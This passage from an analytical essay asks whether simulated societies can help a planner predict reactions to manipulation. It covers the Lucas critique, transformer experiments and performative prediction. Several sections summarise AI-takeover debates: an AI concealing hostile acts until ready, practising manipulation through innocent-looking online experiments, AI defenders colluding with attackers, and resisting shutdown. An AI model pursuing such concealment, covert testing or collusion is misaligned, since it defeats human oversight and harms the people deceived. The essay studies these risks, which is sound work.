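Horton and colleagues make a version of this argument about ordinary economic life. To show that people understood markets long before economics, they quote two passages from the Bible. In one, the prophet Amos denounces merchants who plan to cheat with false balances. In the other, a buyer calls the goods worthless and then boasts about the bargain. Both passages also describe deceptions that somebody saw through. Much of the world's news, history, court records and memoirs likewise describes exposed frauds,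 propaganda and attacks, and how people responded, such as depositors withdrawing their savings or governments expelling diplomats. If a simulation has learned from all this, the objection that it reflects only past behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because the past includes many populations that changed their behaviour after they caught a manipulator.

Experiments in artificial economies support the principle behind this argument. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, generated data under one policy using dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the standard structural models of modern macroeconomics. While the policy lasted, neural networks trained on the data predicted the next period with typical errors below a tenth of a standard deviation. In the simplest economy, Xu then switched to higher and more persistent government spending, and the error of a transformer,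 the kind of network behind language models, rose to 2.9 standard deviations. When Xu trained the same network on the same amount of data from many policies and more extreme shocks, its error under the new policy was 0.3 standard deviations.

Three other economies gave similar results when the new policy, such as a carbon tax, moved the economy into a state it had never been in. When the new policy only kept the economy closer to its usual state, the original errors were already small (roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations), and the wider training helped less or occasionally did slight harm.

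So a model can learn *θ*(*λ*) from examples of many regimes. However, as Xu points out, the policies in Xu's test lay within the range of those in the wider training data. A structural model had also generated the examples as needed, whereas the historical record is haphazard. It includes many bank runs but no case of a government finding out that an AI system had rehearsed a coup against it millions of times.

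*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) suggests that precedents may matter more than motives. It compares ways of forecasting what happens to AI policies, using only information from before each decision. Past cases with known outcomes improved the forecasts more than detailed descriptions of the people and organisations involved. A single prompt that considered all the parties also forecast better than separate agents playing one party each. The language models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind the current ones, so role-playing may have improved since. But if the pattern holds, a simulated society gets much of its accuracy from resemblance to earlier cases, and a planner should trust it less the more a strategy differs from anything on record.

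### A transformer in an artificial economy

The economists Gupta and Imas made the most direct attempt to test a transformer against the Lucas critique in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* Following a suggestion from a fellow economist, Pontus Rendahl, they trained a transformer on an economy whose workings they knew completely, then checked whether it could predict the response to a new policy.

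They chose a New Keynesian model, a small structural model in which households and firms look ahead and a central bank sets the interest rate. They simulated it many times with different parameters, trained the transformer on the results, and held out some parameter sets for testing. Because they had the equations, they could calculate the right answer under any policy, which nobody can do for a real economy.

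In the first test, the transformer predicted output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods in an economy with unfamiliar parameters. Its predictions nearly matched the true paths, including the turning points, and fell slightly short only at the most extreme peaks and drops.

The second test was closer to Lucas's question. Gupta and Imas applied a single shock to the unfamiliar economy, to the natural rate of interest, costs or policy, and compared the predicted effects with the true ones. The transformer generally got the initial direction and the rough long-run size right. In between, its predictions oscillated too much and overshot, sometimes changing sign. A central bank that relied on such a forecast might correctly expect a rate rise to reduce output, but then wrongly prepare for a rebound.

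For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted a linear reduced-form model, which predicts each variable from its own and the others' past values, much as the models of the 1970s did. Its mean squared error was about ten times the transformer's, and it greatly exaggerated the effects of shocks. They concluded that the Lucas critique still holds but has less practical force against transformers, and that economists should get used to structure as "something which can be learned, rather than assumed". The blog post *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* welcomed this view, since general methods with a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge elsewhere in AI.

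After comments from other researchers, Gupta and Imas added a correction. The transformer had been given the parameters of each economy and the shocks that hit it, a large advantage over a model given only past data. They also acknowledged that a standard reduced-form model should fit this economy quite well, which is a reason to doubt the tenfold gap. They therefore ran a new experiment in which the transformer was given only the observable variables. It substantially outperformed a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden state through noisy data.

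A critical blog post, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, argues that even the first results were to be expected. In such a model, the parameters and shocks determine every outcome, so the transformer only had to learn to solve equations whose inputs it already had. The test parameters also came from the same range as the training parameters. When Apoorva Lal tried parameters from outside that range, both the forecasts and the predicted effects of shocks got worse. In the new experiment, the Kalman filter had a single data series to learn from, while the transformer had trained on many.

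The criticism seems right, and it fits Xu's results, in which networks did well within the range of policies they had trained on and badly outside it. The original experiment does show that a transformer can learn how behaviour varies across a family of policies closely enough to be useful for a new member of the family, which could help a planner with a familiar kind of strategy. To refute Lucas, a transformer would have to predict the effects of a policy unlike any in its data, using only the information available to an economist.

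In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a paper with the same title as the blog post, Chib and Tan (2025) at least restricted their transformer to data that economists have. Because real data were scarce, they took 90% of the training data from histories simulated with a structural model. According to the blog post, the forecasts followed the long period of near-zero interest rates surprisingly well. The model then predicted extreme deflation with great confidence just as the largest surge of inflation since the 1980s began. This was ordinary forecasting rather than a test of a change in policy, but it is discouraging that so much simulated data didn't help when conditions changed.

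### Putting the planner inside the simulation

In most rehearsals the planner is outside the simulated society. The agents receive a message or a new rule and respond to it, but never learn anything about who sent it. *LLM Economist* instead makes the planner one of the agents. A language model looks for better tax brackets while the simulated taxpayers live under the ones it has chosen. The taxpayers can then adapt to the planner's pattern of behavior, and the planner has to set taxes for people who have adapted to it.

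A campaign could do the same. Its simulation would include a copy of the campaign that pays local figures week after week, a rival with researchers, and a few journalists who can ask questions and compare notes. In an ordinary rehearsal, the programmer writes into the prompt that the voters know about the payments. Here the simulated people might or might not discover the payments, and voters would hear of any discovery from one another. This is probably the most convincing form of the reply, because it simulates how people come to change their behaviour.

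This reply's weakness is that the timing of the discovery depends on the designer's choices. Ten simulated journalists will find the payments sooner than two, but only if the designer has included evidence, such as a bank record or a relative willing to talk. The simulated rival may also have to simulate the campaign in turn, which starts a regress.

### Whether the motives stay the same

The structural method depends on motives that stay the same when policy changes, and a motive given in a prompt may not. In the dishwasher experiment, mentioning a typical wage of $12 roughly tripled the effect of the minimum wage on experience, from 0.08 to 0.27 years. Horton and colleagues explain that without this information the model may guess the typical wage from the bids. The minimum wage raises the bids, so it can also change the agent's beliefs about the whole market. They reply that people in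 a laboratory would probably make much the same guess. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a planner needs the agents to guess as the real population would, and a prompt about manipulation leaves a lot to guess. An agent told that a foreign government may be behind some posts may also infer that the story is big news, or that the voter follows politics closely.

Words for motives can also change meaning from one situation to another. When an agent divides money and the other player has no say, "self-interested" means taking the larger sum. But self-interest alone doesn't settle the choice in one of the two-stage games, where the agent can either take a guaranteed 500 or let the other player decide whether it gets 800 or nothing.

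A deeper difficulty is that people's motives change. Economists usually hold preferences fixed, which is reasonable when studying how firms respond to a tax credit. But propaganda is often an attempt to change what people want, whom they trust and which side they think they are on. If a planner writes a voter's loyalties into the prompt and holds them fixed, the simulation leaves out the campaign's main effect and much of the possible backlash. The planner could look for a more basic motive, such as a fear of humiliation, and let the loyalties depend on that. But the planner would then need evidence that the fear is stable, which old data on loyalties don't provide.

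### Checking what a model has learned

A model can give good answers for the wrong reasons. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* describes a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on the routes of New York taxis. According to Horton and colleagues, the model gave accurate directions between pairs of intersections that it had not seen together. Yet the street map implied by its answers left out real streets and contained invented ones, and its directions became much less accurate when the researchers added detours, which are small changes of regime. Tests on ordinary journeys had not revealed the problem.

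Horton and colleagues answer that a driver can get around without a map by following simple instructions, such as stopping at stop signs and keeping to the right, and that agents with explicit instructions likewise need less hidden knowledge. They also doubt that the result applies to the most capable models, which have trained on a far broader range of tasks. Both points are reasonable, but the first works only if somebody knows the right instructions. There is no equivalent of the public traffic rules for a town that has just learned that its baker was on a campaign's payroll.

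Getting the structure approximately right is not enough either. Xu tested a simplified version of the true structural model that was accurate near normal conditions. Under extreme shocks, its error was 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for a plain neural network with no economics built in. A planner who simulates agents with roughly realistic motives could therefore do worse than one who only extrapolates.

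According to Horton and colleagues, no statistical procedure can guarantee that a simulation will work in a new setting unless the researcher already has a correct causal model. They suggest testing the agents in a related setting for which there are human data, and trusting them in settings close to it. Suitable data are easy to find for shop prices or wages but scarce for a large secret campaign, and gathering more by experiment would require deceiving a real population.

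### Simulating people who don't know

Structural models often deal with ignorance, although Lucas doubted that anyone could forecast the response to deliberate fooling. The sellers in his Phillips curve example misread prices, and an economist can predict their mistakes from what they see and what they have learned to expect. A programmer can study simulated voters the same way, by showing them the baker's praise and hiding the payment. The town never finds out about the payment in one set of simulations, and does in another.

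Say that the campaign gains 3 points if the payments stay secret and loses 5 if they come out before polling day. With a chance *d* of exposure, the expected result is

3 × (1 − *d*) − 5 × *d* = 3 − 8*d*

so the plan is worthwhile on average only if *d* is below 37.5%. Good agents might give usable estimates of the 3 and the 5. The difficulty is *d*. Sellers have years of experience with prices, and an economist can study the same prices to learn what they expect. With a new trick, neither the voters nor the planner have any such experience.

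Training text is an unreliable guide to *d* because undiscovered deceptions go unrecorded, which makes exposure look more common than it is. People who write about a scandal afterwards also know which clues mattered, so agents trained on their accounts may grow suspicious sooner than real people would. Both errors would make the planner too cautious. The planner could just as easily be too confident, since simulated journalists can follow only the leads the designer thought of, and a real plan may fail because of one the designer overlooked.

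## The reply that a plan can work without predicting the reaction

A planner who can't estimate the chance of exposure might look for a plan that hardly depends on it. Sailors cross an ocean without knowing the third week's weather. They carry sails for different winds and change course when a storm comes up. If a campaign, a government or an AI system can adapt in the same way, a wrong forecast of how people will react may do it little harm.

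Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2022 about whether an AI system could defeat humanity without practising on it first. The debate has taken place largely in blog posts and their comment threads.

### Getting it right the first time

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, published a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the scenario he treats as a minimum, an AI system designs a new technology, gets unwitting people to build the first pieces, and then kills everybody at once. Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objected that this scenario tacitly assumes the AI system would succeed without the failed attempts that human inventors need. Lockheed designed and built a new military aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, but its engineers could draw on decades of experience. The Wright brothers took four years to build a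 successful prototype, and by Sokolsky's count it took another 23 years for anyone to mass-produce aircraft. However fast an AI system thinks, it would have to rely on people to carry out its experiments. Sokolsky guessed that it would need at least 30 years before it could do without them.

Several commenters thought this was far too long. One pointed out that inventors had often left a problem alone for decades, so the dates are weak evidence of how long steady work would take.

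Sokolsky was writing mainly about machines. An inventor can fail many times and still face the same laws of physics, but a planner who fails even once against a government may then face a government that has changed its behaviour.

The commenter anonymousaisafety, whom Sokolsky quotes, extended the argument to people, writing that many takeover scenarios rely on a "strong Psychohistory assumption". Psychohistory is the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* that forecasts what large populations will do. Exact simulation of a complicated system can take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Practical programs therefore search for answers that are good enough, and some of those turn out badly wrong. An AI system would still have to test its ideas in the real world.

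Another commenter under *Contra EY* replied that an AI system doesn't have to solve every hard problem: "You just need to take over the world." It could work out which parts of a plan it can't predict, avoid relying on them, and prepare backups for the rest. Others added examples from engineering. If an estimate of the energy needed to break a chemical bond may be off by 5%, a machine can apply 10% more than estimated. A designer can also choose a design because it is easy to simulate.

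These methods work on chemical bonds because a bond stays the same whatever anyone plans to do to it, but an opponent who learns the size of the planner's safety margin can try to exceed it. The reply applies to people best when their reactions are limited, for example by a deadline or a lack of money.

### How far ahead it pays to plan

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a broader argument about foresight in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI systems to surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that they will be much better at strategy over many years. A bigger computer greatly improves a forecast of tomorrow's weather but hardly improves one for next season. Far enough ahead, the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Plans with long chains of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional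 chess", therefore lose much of their value. They think a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. The heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. The two infer from this that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called this the weakest part of the essay. Experience and other kinds of ability also make a good executive, and the high pay could just as well mean that firms gain a great deal from an able one. Edelman agreed that it might be the weakest point.

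The essay also discusses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and could try a move, see what followed and return to the same position. Nobody can do that in the real world. Suppose that each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance that a 100-step plan avoids them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a system that learns only from final success would rarely have a success to learn from. A simulated society lets a planner rehearse a plan and start again, which is much of its appeal. But the planner then learns how the simulated people respond, which may not be how real people would.

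Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why more intelligence may not extend the horizon very far. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e*₀ and grows at rate *k*, it reaches the largest size *L* that the planner can tolerate after a time

*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*L*/*e*₀)

For example, if errors grow tenfold every three days and the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than the planner needs, the forecast is useful for nine days. A measurement ten times better extends this to twelve days, and one a hundred times better to fifteen. No real measurement is perfect, so even a superintelligence, an AI system with as much cognitive ability as the laws of physics allow, could forecast only a limited time ahead.

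Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They also accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring, but the usual number of wet days is easy to look up. The statistics may be enough for a planner who needs only a majority of voters. In more complicated systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably, and a society that is adapting to a new strategy may be such a system.

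AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and computers have overtaken people at chess. In pinball, neither a person nor an AI system can plan the next move once the ball has bounced more than a few times, so an AI system would need some other advantage, such as faster reactions. But according to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, professional players score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball. This is boring to watch, but a critic in the discussion objected that it still produces a high score, which is what the player wants.

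The example also shows the limits of this reply. Some of the predictable ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, probably because the designer wanted to bring the chaos back. An opponent has the same reason to interfere with whatever the planner relies on.

### Takeover without a long forecast

Critics of Barak and Edelman proposed several ways a system could gain power without predicting far ahead. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, argued that they had misapplied chaos theory, because economic growth and technological progress have followed long trends that haven't settled into noise, which leaves room for long-range planning. Barak answered that simple rules already capture the predictable part, so a more powerful planner gains little there. That answer is stronger for forecasting a trend than for exploiting it. Even if everyone knows that computing power will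 matter in ten years, some will still be much better than others at acquiring it.

Another commenter suggested that a system unable to predict the future could gather money and influence, which are useful in almost any future. Edelman, posting as benedelman, asked why such a system would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with AI tools. The commenter granted that such people might take over too. Edelman then suggested that the defences societies use against power-hungry people, such as coordination and deterrence, might also stop an AI system that wasn't far more capable than its opponents.

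Christiano shared Barak and Edelman's doubts about an AI system that outwits humanity at three-dimensional chess, but thought they greatly underestimated how hard defence would be. If AI systems become superhuman at short tasks, people will depend on them to detect and contain other AI systems. If many of these systems have goals that conflict with people's, the ones used for defence may join the attackers. Christiano put the overall risk at roughly 10–20%.

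This may be the best answer to the reflexivity objection in the AI case. The planner has less need to predict how people will react if people have handed much of that reaction over to the planner's allies. It still needs to predict what those allies will do, and it needs people to come to rely on them without becoming alarmed along the way.

The dispute continued in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, one question the book addresses is whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Sokolsky had asked a similar question three years earlier.

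### Depending less on the forecast

A planner can choose a plan that works under many possible reactions, correct the plan along the way, finish before others react, or avoid being noticed. Each option replaces a full forecast of the reaction with a narrower forecast, which may be easier to get right.

**Holding up across many reactions.** In an earlier example, a campaign that attacked its rival's record on hospital closures gained three points if the rival kept quiet and lost one if the rival released a damaging story. Suppose the campaign could promise to keep the local hospital open instead.

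| Rival's reply | Attack on the rival's record | Promise about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | +3 | +1 |
| Disputes the facts | +1 | +1 |
| Releases a damaging story | −1 | 0 |

The promise is safer, but the campaign gives up two points if the rival keeps quiet. A planner who fears the worst may choose by the bottom row alone. Either way, the choice is only as good as the list of replies. Running the simulation a thousand times adds little if every run uses the same language model and omits the same possibility.

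Backups have a similar weakness. They protect much better against accidents than against people who learn from the first failure. If a plan has ten steps and each works 94% of the time, the plan works 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, of the time. If every step has an independent, equally reliable backup, a step fails only when both versions fail (0.06 × 0.06), and the plan works about 96% of the time. But a failed step may alert an opponent. If that cuts a backup's chance of working to 50%, the plan's chance drops to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. It drops further if the alerted opponent also blocks later steps.

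Planners can correct a plan as events unfold. Suppose a navigator's error doubles every day. An error of one metre would grow to more than a kilometre in ten days, but if the navigator corrects it back to one metre each day, it never exceeds two metres. The economic forecasters Lucas described did much the same when they re-estimated their equations.

The method assumes that the planner can see the reaction promptly, that early mistakes are survivable, and that the planner adjusts faster than the opponents. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued about the last condition. One claimed that chaos helps a planner who can keep intervening, because small nudges can have large effects. Another replied that much less intelligent people can undo the nudges if they observe and respond more quickly. They can also make some decisions at random, so that nobody can steer them. The planner has to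 reserve resources for corrections, and an opponent who stays quiet on purpose can make the planner correct in the wrong direction.

A plan that finishes before others react requires a forecast of how long the reaction will take, but not of what it will be. If the visible part of a plan takes six days and opponents need ten to agree on a response, the planner has four days to spare. The planner can roughly estimate the opponents' ten days from how quickly institutions have responded to past attacks, though a government in an emergency may skip steps that it normally takes.

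The result also has to last. An election result is hard to reverse, but someone who seizes a government has to run the country afterwards. Sokolsky made a similar point about an AI system that tried to get rid of people. Even making a pencil takes a supply chain with millions of workers, and the system would need a far more elaborate one to keep its computers running. A commenter answered that a system facing certain shutdown might accept poor odds of rebuilding the economy by itself. Another replied that the system would have to keep itself running before it could rebuild anything.

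Speed also leaves little time for correction, and slow preparations can reveal the plan before the fast part begins. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would leave the world too little time for "slow trial and error". That would help a planner whose opponents are slow institutions, but the planner's simulation would also go out of date sooner because society would be changing so quickly.

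**Never being noticed.** If nobody notices a plan, nobody can set out to defeat it. The planner then needs only to know how likely discovery is, but this is the number that rehearsal estimates badly. Small risks also add up. If each of *n* acts has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the chance that somebody discovers at least one is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If each act has a 1% risk of discovery, the chance that at least one of a hundred acts is discovered is 63%. Investigators who find one act will probably look for others, so the later acts may be riskier than the first.

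People can also adjust to the effects of a plan they know nothing about, as commuters do when the buses are full. The planner can prevent this only by keeping its interventions too small to change what people expect, which limits what the interventions can achieve. Secrecy also makes it harder to get help. One commenter under *Contra EY* expected that an AI system with people's cooperation would invent things much faster than people could, but thought a need for secrecy might slow it down a lot.

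The four approaches interfere with one another. Backups give investigators more to find, and a plan that has to finish in six days leaves no time to wait for evidence that it is going wrong.

### A test also warns the opponents

A planner who doubts a simulation can test part of the plan on real people. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and a test would provide some. But the test may also show opponents what the planner is doing.

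Suppose a plan would succeed with probability *p*₀ if the planner acted now. A test would raise this to *p*₁ if nobody noticed it. There is a chance *a* that the test alerts the opponents, and the plan would then succeed only with probability *q*. The test is worthwhile if

(1 − *a*) × *p*₁ + *a* × *q* > *p*₀

which means that *a* must be smaller than (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(*p*₁ − *q*).

If a test would raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%, and alerted opponents would reduce it to 10%, the planner can accept a risk of up to 0.2/0.6, or 33%, that the test alerts them. If the test goes unnoticed and a second one would raise the chance from 70% to 75%, the acceptable risk falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. As the planner learns more, each further test adds less to the chance of success and puts more of it at risk. To use the formula, the planner has to estimate *a* and *q*, which both depend on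 how people behave when they become suspicious.

A test that nobody notices can show whether voters like a message, how quickly a rumour spreads, or whether a disguise works, but it can't show what people do when they notice. To learn how a government responds to an attack, the planner has to make it believe that it is under attack, and by then it may have begun to prepare for the next one. This is the information that a simulation of past behaviour is most likely to lack, and it is also the most dangerous to collect.

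There are partial ways around this. A planner can study other people's attacks without taking the risk itself, although defenders can study the same attacks. A test in a small, isolated community may not alert anyone elsewhere, but the community may differ from the real target. Commenters under *Contra EY* suggested that an AI system could get the data it needs from experiments that look innocent or even benefit people. One thought that a system could practise manipulation through small social experiments online, such as making a video channel popular without anyone guessing that the videos were fake, where failure would do it little harm. These seem good ways to learn about ordinary behaviour and minor deceptions. They are a poor guide to a large deception, because a government that uncovers a plot against it reacts much more strongly than most people do when they find out that a video is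 fake.

A patient planner could also earn enough trust to experiment openly. In Sokolsky's own forecast, an AI system lives peacefully with people for decades while it runs experiments that they believe will raise living standards, and turns on them only when it is ready. Yudkowsky has described a system that conceals every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. Waiting works only if nobody shuts the system down or overtakes it first. The system would also have to recognise when it was ready. To tell a 99% plan from a 99.9999% plan, it would have to know about reactions too rare to appear in any record, using a simulation it had never tested against opponents who knew what it was doing.

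## Whether a forecast can survive the reaction it causes

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can try to correct for the reaction in advance. But people will then react to the corrected forecast, which will need another correction, and so on without end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts can defeat themselves, and that accurate economic forecasting is therefore generally impossible.

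Two papers published in 1954 proved that the corrections can end. If people's reaction to a forecast is smooth enough, at least one forecast still comes true after everybody has heard it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed it for election polls.

A planner who tests a strategy in secret publishes no forecast but has a similar problem. Once people react to the strategy, a different one may be better, and people will react to that one too. The planner wants a fixed point, a strategy that is still the best after people have reacted to it.

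### A forecast that comes true after people hear it

Polls can lead some voters to join the side that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others to move to the side that is behind (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are.

Suppose that the underdog effect is stronger. A newspaper forecasts that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, and the candidate actually gets

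*V* = 0.70 − 0.3*p*

A forecast of 55% leads to a result of 53.5%, and a forecast of 53.5% leads to 53.95%, so both are wrong, though the second is closer. The forecast that comes true satisfies *p* = 0.70 − 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.70/1.3, or about 53.8%.

A forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains Simon's argument with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the result up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The reaction is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no result can be below 0%, and ends on or below it, because no result can be above 100%. If the line is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch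 the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point matches the result. For many forecasts at once, such as the vote shares of several parties, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, from topology, instead of the drawing.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. They concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting society lie in private prediction. To find the right public forecast, the forecaster must privately know how people would respond to every possible forecast. According to the reflexivity objection, a planner can't learn this from past behaviour.

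### Correcting the forecast step by step

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could try to find the right forecast by trial. The newspaper publishes a forecast, sees how people respond, and publishes that result as its next forecast. Whether this works depends on the strength of the reaction. In a second electorate, each extra point in the forecast costs the candidate 1.5 points:

*V* = 1.30 − 1.5*p*

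Here the correct forecast is 1.30/2.5, or 52%.

| Forecast | Weak reaction (0.70 − 0.3*p*) | Strong reaction (1.30 − 1.5*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After 1 correction | 0.535 | 0.475 |
| After 2 | 0.5395 | 0.5875 |
| After 3 | 0.5382 | 0.4188 |
| After 4 | 0.5386 | 0.6719 |
| Correct forecast | 0.5385 | 0.52 |

When the reaction is weak, each correction leaves an error in the opposite direction, 0.3 times the size of the last one. When the reaction is strong, each correction multiplies the error by 1.5, so the forecast swings more widely each time until it reaches 0% or 100%.

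The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 theorem to mean that public forecasts are possible if such a series of corrections settles down. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". The theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, and one exists in both electorates. A forecaster who knows the formula can solve for the correct forecast, and one who doesn't can make smaller corrections, for instance by moving only halfway to the latest result. In the second electorate, this gives 55%, then 51.25%, then 52.2%, and soon settles at 52%. Smaller corrections work well when there is one number to adjust, but not always when there are thousands.

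### What the theorem takes for granted

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) objects that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find this out. Suppose that half the voters in the second electorate ignore the newspaper and vote as though it had forecast 50%. The believers give the candidate 52% of their votes and the others give 55%, so the forecast of 52%, which would have been correct if everyone had believed it, is followed by a result of 53.5%.

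Past records may not reveal the reaction either. Both formulas above give 55% when the forecast is 50%. If every earlier poll was close to 50%, both formulas fit the record, and a planner could calibrate a simulation to the wrong one. A planner who chose the weak reaction would publish its fixed point, 53.8%, as the forecast. If the reaction is really the strong one, the candidate gets 49.2% and loses, even though the planner calculated the fixed point correctly.

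Palacio-Vera also offers some grounds for optimism, using a model in which people learn from their own wrong expectations. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough of them, the group settles into a stable pattern anyway, and a forecaster can predict it publicly without knowing who believes the forecast. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If they fully believe a forecast that the bank will fail, it fails, and if they fully believe a forecast that it will survive, it survives. Both forecasts are fixed points, so paying the forecaster for accuracy would not by itself decide between them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of incentive for predictions that affect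 their own outcomes.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Adding more data to a public forecast may therefore not solve the problem.

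Other critics have attacked Simon's use of continuous quantities. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A person can't cast a fraction of a vote. The economist Steven Durlauf thought that this missed the point, and for a large electorate he seems to be right. With a million voters, the vote share changes in steps too small to matter. In the first electorate, a forecast of 54% leads to a result of 53.8%, so the forecast is correct to the nearest whole point.

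The objection is much more serious when a crowd reacts to a threshold or a few people make one large decision. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home whenever a forecast puts the candidate above 50%, so that the candidate gets 48% after such a forecast and 53% after any other. No forecast can then come true, because any forecast above 50% is too high and any other is too low. Governments often react with all-or-nothing decisions too, such as whether to ban a company or declare an emergency.

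*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the more basic criticism that the hard part of Simon's proof is justifying its assumptions about society, not the mathematics. The theorem assumes a settled relationship between forecasts and results, and no theorem can establish that a real society has one.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. For example, a bank trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay. Once the bank uses the model, applicants respond to it, and the new records no longer resemble the old ones. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new records, which may change applicants' behaviour again. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt described this loop mathematically and called it performative prediction.

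They defined two kinds of solution. A stable model is the best possible one for the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining gives the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error of all when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. If *D*(*m*) stands for the data that result from using model *m*, and Risk(*m*, *D*) for the model's average error on data *D*, then

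- a stable model *m* has the lowest Risk(*m*′, *D*(*m*)) of any model *m*′, with the data held fixed;
- an optimal model *m* has the lowest Risk(*m*, *D*(*m*)), with the data changing as the model changes.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bank that has two equal groups of applicants. In a version with convenient numbers, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay if the bank treated everyone alike. The model predicts a repayment rate of 50% + *m* for the first group and 50% − *m* for the second. Treating the groups differently widens the real gap, perhaps because the favoured group gets cheaper loans, and the actual rates become 70% + 0.2*m* and 30% − 0.2*m*.

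The bank starts with *m* = 0 and sees rates of 70% and 30%, so it retrains to *m* = 20%. The real rates then move to 74% and 26%, so the bank retrains to 24%. The next value is 24.8%, and the model settles at 25%, where its predictions are exactly right, though another model would have a smaller error.

| | Model predicts | Applicants repay | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
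| Optimal model | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |
| Announces 100% and 0%, uses another model | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0.16 |

The optimal model gets the rates wrong but still has a lower error, because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes each applicant easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

In the last row, the bank deceives its applicants by announcing one model, which they respond to, and using another to make its decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that an institution can do better this way than at either of the usual solutions. The gain depends on applicants continuing to believe the announcement. The researchers include a penalty for deception in their mathematics, which can represent lost reputation or customers who leave, but they don't use it to derive how a population behaves after discovering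 the deception.

Retraining reaches a stable model if the reaction is weak enough. The condition is that

ρ = *Lβ*/*α* < 1

Here *L* measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, *β* how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model, and *α* how steeply the error curves upwards around the best model. In the vote examples, with squared error, *β* and *α* cancel out, so ρ is the size of the reaction, 0.3 or 1.5. After *k* rounds of retraining, the distance from the stable model is at most ρᵏ times its starting value. To reduce it to 1% of that value, the planner needs four rounds if ρ is 0.3 and 44 if ρ is 0.9.

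### Just above the threshold

A stable model may still exist when ρ is above 1, but for six years nobody knew whether a better method than retraining could find it efficiently. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026) that finding one is PPAD-complete as soon as ρ is slightly above 1.

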